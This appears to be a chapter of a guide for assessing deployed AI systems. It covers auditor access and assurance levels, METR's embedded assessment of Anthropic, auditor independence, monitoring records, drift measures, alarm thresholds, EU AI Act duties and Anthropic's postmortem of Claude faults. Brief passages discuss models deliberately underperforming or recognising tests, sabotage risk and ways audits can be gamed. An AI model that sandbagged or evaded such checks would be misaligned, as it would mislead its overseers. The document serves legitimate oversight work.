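The benefits office could run a similar trial by sending a random half of its claims through the AI system and the rest through its old checks. It could compare how much money each half wrongly paid out and how long honest claimants waited. It would also need to check a random sample of claims from each half thoroughly to find the errors each method missed.

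Trials are slow, however. The last woman joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out more than three years later. The trial tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software, and version 2.1 is now available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This comparison is a good reason to expect the trial's results to hold for version 2.1, but nobody randomised women to that version. A frontier developer that releases a major model every few months could not wait this long for a trial.

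### What different kinds of access allow

Outsiders who test a general-purpose model lack the Michigan team's two advantages. They usually have no records of what happened after people used the model, and they see only what the developer lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to the model's internals and information about how the developer built it, as well as sending queries and reading answers.

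An assessor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists, for example by getting the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. But if the model gives a useless answer, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be refusing or deliberately underperforming. To distinguish these cases, the assessor needs at least a version of the model without safety filters or trained refusals, and preferably the model's written reasoning.

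Access to internals means access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). With this access, assessors can retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability it seemed to lack quickly appears. They can also look for signs that the model recognises a test without saying so. They can't be sure what they have found, because researchers don't fully understand model internals.

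An assessor can search the training data for leaked test items and check records of computing use for training runs that nobody mentioned. A company might show auditors a well-behaved public model while its staff use a more capable one with fewer restrictions. The auditor would then draw the wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate assessment of one model, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness."

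Interviews with staff help an assessor learn whether people follow the written process and which records to request. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, gives priority to these interviews. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because the auditor "can't get anything done". He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team.

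According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. A few had early access or could see a model's reasoning, and very few could examine its internals. Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, since a leaked copy of the weights could let a rival or a criminal run the model without its safeguards. Auditors can avoid some of that risk by working on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried out technology that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer, but so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

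### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
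| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, its written reasoning and some internal information | Most of what the company says | In use | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
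| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals, all training data and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, beyond the absence of unknown ways to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

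A vendor might run its test five times and keep only the passing result. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably accept the vendor's statement that it ran the test once. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the tests and read a sample of the logs, and might notice a missing run. At AAL-3, the auditor would have a full account of the vendor's computing use, which should show all five runs. AAL-4 is for a vendor willing to falsify that account too.

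An early example of AAL-1 is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging work was very low, and it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

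Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote, they judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and they call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. The scale is still useful, because a reader can apply it to any audit by asking what the company would have had to fake to get the same result. In an AAL-1 audit, a company could fake a lot.

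### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because faster research leaves less time to test each new model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. The Associated Press summary in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) leaves out the limit to well-specified tasks and reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

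METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer limited to queries or published documents could not have discovered this.

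The main limitation is that readers can see little of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

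An outsider therefore can't check METR's reasoning and has to decide whether to trust METR. Companies don't always redact this much. For an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment covered the speed of research, which is much closer to a trade secret.

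METR has also disagreed openly with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. Anthropic hadn't published the full survey, and METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether leaving out such evidence was appropriate.

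### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Illinois will forbid fees that depend on the result of its mandatory audits, but the developer will still hire the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

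Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. To keep every client below 15%, a firm would need at least seven clients. That is hard when only a few companies build frontier models, so a specialist firm would need other work too. But a firm that sells consulting to the companies it audits has a different conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

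Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay auditors, such as fees from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so its interests are closer to the public's. They don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on fees from AI companies. But these companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and much of its work depends on this. An evaluator can worry about losing access even if no company threatens to withdraw it. METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove, which at least lets readers take them into account.

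Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar conditions. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other lines of business, so an assessor should ask what else Anthropic and Accenture buy from each other.

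### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

Amodei proposed the arrangement with METR in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The aims included letting outsiders verify that a slowdown was real and addressing a weakness in the company's own reports, which already run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

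The obvious danger is capture, where evaluators adopt the company's view. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Both critics also object to the redactions. Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The November assessment partly supports them. The unfavourable finding stayed in, but most of the best evidence for it was redacted.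 A company could considerably weaken a finding it disliked just by removing the evidence.

METR has so far shown little sign of capture. Its November finding was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slowdown, and it appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the access. But this is a weak test, because friendships take longer than three weeks to form. A better test would be whether METR's reports are still as critical after two years.

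Keeping auditors outside the building isn't a good solution either, because they would see mostly what the company chose to send and would be unlikely to learn that a document was missing. A company could instead rotate the evaluators every year or so and make them wait before taking a job there. A second team that had never worked at the company could read the full evidence and check the first team's conclusions. An outside arbiter could rule on disputed redactions, which would answer Edwards's objection more directly than any promise by the company.

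### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is useful only if the staff can speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and contact with METR became part of the dispute.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say publicly what information was involved.

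The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the reason he was given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

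The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a vague policy mainly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge between the two accounts, an investigator would need the policy in force at the time, the messages to METR, the terms METR was working under, and records of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

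Whoever is right, OpenAI employees now have a reason to hesitate when an evaluator asks them a question. An assessor can reduce that problem before starting work. The contract should state what staff may share and with whom, protect anyone who stays within those limits from punishment, and let staff talk to the assessor without a manager present. If the company refuses these terms, the assessor should say so in the report and give less weight to staff interviews.

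## What monitoring records can reveal

A test before release describes the system as it was then. Afterwards, claimants change how they apply, governments change the rules and vendors change the software. GAO repeats an example from its forum, in which an AI system trained on 2019 traffic patterns might have been little use in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. Question 7 is about what the deployer records while the system is in use and whether those records would reveal the failures that matter. Question 8 is about what change triggers action.

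### What a deployer can record

Each claim at the benefits office can leave five kinds of record.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the claim as the system received it | New kinds of claim, blank fields, a broken data feed | Whether the system judged the claim correctly |
| Outputs: the score and any flag | A jump in the share of claims flagged | Whether the flags were right |
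| Versions: the model, cut-off and settings, with times | Which change came just before a problem | Changes the vendor made without telling the office |
| Human overrides: the caseworker's decision and the time it took | Staff who clear or uphold almost every flag | Why they did so, unless they record a reason |
| Later outcomes: appeals, repayments, annual reviews | Whether the decision was right | Anything about claims nobody looked at again |

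The records are most useful when the office can link them claim by claim. Suppose the share of claims flagged jumps from 6.5% to 9% one Monday. The office can see the jump in the outputs, but it needs the other records to find the cause. The version log shows that the vendor changed nothing that weekend, and the inputs show that the income field is blank on claims taken with a new telephone script. Without the inputs, the office might have spent a week disputing the cause with the vendor.

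Overrides are harder to interpret. About three in four flags at the office are on correct claims, so a caseworker should clear about three in four. A caseworker who upholds 90% might have a batch with more incorrect claims than usual, or might be trusting the system without checking. The office can find out by giving some of the same claims to a second caseworker who can't see the flags. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors aren't enough when people and an AI system share work, because many serious failures come from how they divide it. At the benefits office, it would help to also log whether the caseworker opened the claimant's documents before deciding.

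NIST has collected practitioners' complaints about many topics, including logging. In 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six kinds by what each checks: whether the system still works as intended, whether the infrastructure runs steadily, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. The paper lists problems and open questions but doesn't test any method, so it is better evidence of what practitioners struggle with than of what works.

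One of those problems is that logs are scattered. The vendor may hold the scores, a cloud company the error messages, and the office the caseworkers' decisions, each with its own clock and numbering. In a group of AI agents, communication delays can make it impossible to record what every agent was doing at one moment. Staff may also use an AI tool through a personal account, which leaves the employer with no log. An assessor can check whether the records can be linked by picking 20 claims at random and asking the office to reconstruct each one from start to finish.

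The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission's official online copy of *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support both the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation (RGPD's fuller text of *Article 12*). For hiring and benefits systems, the requirement starts in December 2027.

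BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's working notes on the Act, points out that deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. That is too short for many purposes. If the benefits office discovers overpayments at an annual review, it may already have deleted the log it needs to explain them. A deployer should keep its logs until after the slowest outcome is known, as far as privacy law allows.

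### Data drift and model drift

Data drift occurs when the inputs stop resembling the training data, for example because the benefits office receives different kinds of claims. In model drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same kind of claim becomes more or less likely to be wrong.

A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check credit scores. The office sorts claims into groups and compares each group's share in the training data, p, with its share now, q:

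PSI = the sum, over all groups, of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

If nothing has changed, every q equals its p and the index is zero. Here is an example based on how people file their claims:

| Filing method | Share in training data (p) | Share now (q) | (q − p) × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 50% | 70% | 0.067 |
| Paper | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Telephone | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |

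By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.18 is moderate. These limits don't measure harm, and they ignore sample size. With ten groups and only 100 recent claims, the index would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed. An office that checks small batches against a limit of 0.1 will therefore get many false alarms.

Inputs can drift without doing harm. The figures in the table might mean only that the office launched a good mobile form, and the system may be as accurate on online claims as on paper ones. The office should check its error rate on online claims, but it has no reason yet to retrain the system.

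Harm can also occur without data drift. Suppose the government lowers the savings limit for a benefit from 16,000 to 10,000. People with 12,000 in savings keep filing the same claims, so the index stays at zero. They no longer qualify, but the system still passes their claims because it was trained on decisions made under the old limit. This is model drift, and measuring the inputs alone cannot detect it.

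A system can also do harm without either kind of drift. If it has flagged too many people writing in a second language since its first day, the drift charts will show no change. Drift measures compare the system with its starting point, so they are useful only if the office knows that the starting point was acceptable. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines.

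To detect model drift, the office needs to know the outcomes of claims. It can calculate what share of claims scoring between 80 and 100 the caseworkers found to be wrong. If that share falls from 40% last year to 25% this year, and the caseworkers haven't become more lenient, a high score is now a weaker sign that a claim is wrong. The office already has the data for this check because it reviews every flagged claim, but it has no outcomes to compare for claims below the cut-off.

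### Errors that the office never sees

Because the office checks only flagged claims, the 400 wrong claims that the system misses each year go into the files as correct. The office can calculate from its records that 25% of flagged claims were wrong, but not that the system catches 80% of wrong claims, because that requires knowing how many the system missed. If the system began to miss 800 a year, the main sign would be a fall in the number of wrong claims it caught, which a manager could easily mistake for a fall in fraud.

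Retraining can make the problem worse. If the vendor trains the next version on the office's files, that version will learn to treat the 400 missed claims as correct and will probably miss similar ones. If the vendor trains it only on claims that caseworkers checked, it will learn almost nothing about the kinds of claim the system never flags.

Employers and lenders never learn how the people they rejected would have done, so their records can't show whether those rejections were right. In hospitals, if staff respond early to a correct alert and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

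The remedy is to check a random sample of the 93,500 claims a year that the system doesn't flag. If the office checks 2,000 of them and finds nine wrong ones, its best estimate is about 420 missed claims a year. Because nine is a small count, the 95% range is wide, from roughly 190 to 800. The system's catch rate could then be from 67% to 89%, so the office can't tell whether the vendor is meeting the contract's minimum of 75%.

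A sample of 10,000 claims, or about 200 a week, would turn up about 43 wrong ones. This would narrow the range for missed claims to between 280 and 525, and for the catch rate to between 75% and 85%, which is just enough to support the conclusion that the vendor meets the contract. It would also take more work than the existing checks, in which caseworkers review only 6,500 flagged claims a year.

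The office can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as among claims that scored just below the cut-off. It must still give every unflagged claim some known chance of selection, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers shouldn't know which claims the system flagged, so the office should mix some flagged claims in with those they review. It can pay the sampled claims on time and review them afterwards, so that the review doesn't delay payments to honest claimants.

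Other outcomes arrive late. If most errors are found at an annual review, the latest complete figures describe the system as it was a year ago, perhaps three versions back. Recent months will also look better than they are, because many of their errors haven't been found yet. A fair comparison counts errors found within the same time after each claim, such as three months for both January's and April's claims. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes correct answers for checking a live system as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and they report that workshop participants had the same problem.

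### Working out an alarm rule

Suppose the office also runs a chatbot that gives claimants 10,000 answers a week, and reviewers have found that 2% are normally wrong. The office wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 4%. Each week, staff review a random sample of answers and count the errors.

The number of errors found in reviewed answers will vary by chance even if the chatbot doesn't change. The standard deviation measures the usual size of that variation. For n reviewed answers and an error rate of p, it is √(n × p × (1 − p)). A traditional rule is to raise an alarm when the count is at least three standard deviations above normal. With 200 reviews and a normal error rate of 2%, the normal count is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so the threshold is 10 errors.

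| | 200 reviews a week | 1,000 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected at the normal 2% | 4 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Alarm | 10 errors | 34 errors |
| Errors expected at 4% | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of catching the doubling in a given week | 28% | 85% |
| False alarms | About one every two and a half years | Fewer than one every five years |

With 200 reviews a week, the expected count after the doubling is 8, which is still below the alarm threshold, so the alarm sounds only if a sample happens to contain more wrong answers than expected. The office has about a 73% chance of noticing the change within four weeks, and on average the chatbot will have given about 700 extra wrong answers before the alarm sounds. With 1,000 reviews a week, the average is about 230. At five minutes a review, 200 reviews take about 17 hours of staff time a week and 1,000 take 83, which is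 more than two full-time jobs.

The office could instead lower the alarm threshold to 8 errors and keep the small sample. It would then have a 55% chance of catching the doubling in a given week, but would also get a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the office responds to an alarm. It can tolerate several false alarms a year if each leads to a two-hour investigation, but if each means switching off the chatbot, staff will soon start looking for reasons to ignore them.

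An alarm based on the overall error rate can miss a large rise in errors within a small group. Suppose the overall rate rises from 2% to 4%, and all the extra errors fall on the 10% of answers that go to people writing in a second language. The error rate for that group has risen from 2% to 22%, but the weekly alarm still has only a 28% chance of going off. A separate sample of 200 answers from this group would contain about 44 errors instead of 4, which would be easy to notice. Reviewing 200 more answers from the group most at risk is often a better use of time than reviewing 200 more at random.

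A second AI model can also grade all 10,000 answers. Suppose it spots 90% of the wrong answers but also marks 3% of the right ones as wrong. In a normal week with 200 errors, it would report about 470, so its count is useless as an estimate of the error rate. But if the true rate doubled, the count would rise to about 650, far more than chance would explain. The count is therefore good for detecting a rise in errors, as long as the grader's own error rates stay constant. People still have to check a random sample of its verdicts, because an update from the grader's vendor can make the count jump even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

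### GAO's questions about the monitoring plan

GAO asks what monitoring plan the organisation has, how often it monitors, and whether that frequency is feasible and suits the use. GAO wants the frequency to reflect how much damage a wrong output could do and how fast the world changes. A system that recognises objects in photos may need fewer checks than one that detects fraudulent emails, because the objects look much the same from year to year while fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. The chatbot's office should be able to give similar reasons for reviewing answers weekly rather than monthly.

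GAO's auditors also ask whether the organisation based its acceptable range for drift on a risk assessment, and what it uses to detect departures from that range. A good answer would include the figures in the table above. Without them, an auditor could not tell that an organisation reviewing 200 outputs a week will miss a doubling of the error rate most weeks.

The traceability questions cover whether the organisation recorded its monitoring results and any corrective action, and how often and why it updated the system. GAO also suggests recording the effect of each correction. Workshop participants told NIST that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear, so an assessor should ask who receives the alarm and what that person can do about it.

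A log without any alarms warrants a closer look. The system may have been stable for two years, the alarm may be too insensitive, or nobody may have counted the errors. The weekly counts can help to settle this, because real counts vary. A reviewer who reports exactly four errors every week is probably not checking the answers. The assessor can also slip ten answers with known errors into the next sample and see how many the staff find.

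### Article 72 and its missing template

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. They must base this work on the monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation, and the effort should be proportionate to the risks. The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers.

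The vendor is responsible for monitoring, but the deployer holds the most useful data. Only the benefits office knows which flags its caseworkers upheld and which payments it later had to recover. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so the vendor isn't guaranteed to receive any. The contract should specify which outcomes the office will send, in what form and how often. If it doesn't, the vendor may monitor only what its own servers record, such as scores and response times.

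The Act originally gave the Commission the power to impose a single template for the monitoring plan. The European Union removed that power in this year's Digital Omnibus, arguing that providers needed flexibility to suit the plan to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin for hiring and benefits systems. Until then, providers and assessors have no official model to work from, though GAO's questions would be a reasonable substitute.

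It is not certain when Article 72 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, therefore treats the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. Read literally, the same argument would cover benefits systems. But the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements the provider has to check compliance with. Until those sections apply, there is little compliance to monitor, so an assessor would be unwise to base a finding on the August 2026 date without legal advice.

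### How banks compare predictions with outcomes

Banks have compared models' predictions with results for much longer than most users of AI have. The current American guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, so a bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 as current is out of date. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the same change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

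The guidance describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Suppose a model predicted that 60 of 2,000 loans (3%) would default within a year, and 100 did. Chance would normally explain a difference of only about 15 either way, so the bank should look for another cause. The model might have drifted, or a recession might have hit many borrowers at once. The calculation doesn't allow for a recession because it treats each loan as independent. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own limits, the guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

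Banks should also monitor models for the effects of changes in products, clients and markets. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor won't reveal the code. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Many AI monitoring teams probably lack that standing.

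The guidance is a weak audit criterion, though. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit model but not its customer chatbot. The consultancy KPMG notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and agents.

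Outcomes analysis is also harder for a chatbot than for a model that predicts loan defaults. The bank can see whether a loan defaulted, but a chatbot's answer may be partly right, and nobody may ever find out what the customer did with it. The bank could still use the method by choosing an outcome it can check, such as whether customers who asked how to dispute a payment went on to file the right form.

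### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. On 17 September, the company published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one of the most detailed public accounts of a monitoring failure at a frontier developer.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.

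The third came from a change Anthropic made on 25 or 26 August to how Claude picks its next word. The model gives each possible word a probability, and the software then chooses among the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding those words, and a hidden fault in that method sometimes discarded the most likely word. A temporary fix from December 2024 had masked the fault until engineers removed the fix, believing they had solved the underlying problem. Claude could then succeed on a question once and fail on it the next time, depending on such unrelated details as whether a debugging tool was running.

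Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, engineers tried out the models themselves, and new versions went to a small group of users first. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged model could still reach the right final answer on a benchmark. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a real decline is hard to distinguish from chance.

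The faults were in the servers and their software, so a hash of the model file wouldn't have revealed them. A version log has to cover every part of the system that produces an answer, including the type of hardware and the rules for routing requests. Anthropic found it hard to connect the complaints with particular changes. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff didn't immediately suspect that day's routing change, because such changes were routine.

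Averages also hid the extent of the damage. With a fault in 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 200 answers would have contained only one or two affected ones. But over the whole period, about 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server. Counting affected users as well as requests would have given a more accurate picture.

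Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. They began complaining in early August, but at first the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and began fixing the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared. Users' descriptions and examples then helped engineers separate three faults that produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users' reports also led Anthropic to reverse the change for an older model, Claude Opus 3, on 12 September.

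Complaints can help find a problem but are a poor way to measure it. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Complaints may double because there are twice as many faults, or because one post about a fault was widely shared. When complaints surge, a developer should draw a random sample at once, since only the sample can show how common the problem is.

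Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. When a user pressed the "thumbs down" button, engineers got both a warning and a conversation they could read.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. Continuous testing would address the routing fault most directly, because that fault existed only in the live system. The account is Anthropic's own, and dated entries in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), match the last part of the timeline, but an assessor would want the routing logs and weekly complaint counts before accepting the percentages.

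### Privacy and inspection

The Claude case is a good argument for letting engineers read more conversations, but people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and many would stop if they thought staff were reading. A benefits claim can be just as personal. Even with names removed, the times and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them. Rao and colleagues also report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

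Much monitoring doesn't require anyone to read content. The office can count flags, overrides and errors, measure response times, and calculate the PSI from data that contain no free text. A program can look for a specific fault, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question, and report only the number of cases. Anthropic has added such a check to its release process. These methods are weakest against new kinds of failure, because somebody has to know what to look for.

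Another method is to have an AI model summarise how people use a system, as Anthropic's tool Clio does. The model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and staff see the groups but not the conversations. An analyst might learn that many people were asking for help with rejected benefit claims, and that the number had doubled in a week.

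A tool that summarizes conversations has to leave out small groups to protect individuals, so it can miss rare failures. If it hides any topic raised by fewer than 1,000 people, a fault that gives 40 people dangerous medical advice will never appear. The summaries can also be wrong, and checking them requires reading some of the conversations. Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't establish for certain what a user intended, and that its findings may not carry over to other AI systems. For an assessor, a summary is good evidence of what people commonly do with a system but very weak evidence that something never happens.

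Data about groups raise a similar conflict. To discover that a system fails people of one ethnic background, someone has to record ethnic background, which European law heavily restricts. The European Union's Digital Omnibus now lets deployers as well as providers process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. They must show that other data wouldn't be enough, keep the data secure, withhold them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Deployers therefore have less reason to say that they can't legally check for discrimination. Because they can't pass the data on, an independent assessor may see only the totals.

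A sensible compromise is to restrict and log access to the content of conversations. Staff would work from counts and summaries by default. When an alarm goes off, two or three authorised reviewers could open a random sample of the affected conversations, with names removed, and the system would record who read what and why. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could use AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to hand over. The auditor would need to choose the questions and test the summariser on conversations with known faults, because a company that controls both could steer it away from the worst cases.

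## Incidents, updates and withdrawals

Users noticed Anthropic's server faults before the company's own tests detected them. Question 9 is about such reports, what harm they describe, and what goes unreported. Question 10 is about who can change or stop the system, and whether anyone tests it again after a change. Retesting matters because incidents often lead to hurried changes, which can cause another incident if nobody tests them.

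### What an incident report can establish

One well-documented report is enough to prove that a failure can happen. If the benefits vendor says its system never loses a claimant's documents, a single case of lost documents proves the vendor wrong.

A report can sometimes establish the cause too, if the office kept the input, the version and the settings. The assessor runs the same claim through the same version, then runs it again without the suspected cause. If the system flags the claim when the income field is blank and clears it when the field is filled in, the blank field explains the flag. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the assessor would have to run each variant many times.

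Reports can't show how often a system fails, because their number depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

If reports about the office's chatbot double, the cause may be more failures, more users or a new complaint button. The office can look up how often the chatbot was used, but it rarely knows what share of failures people report.

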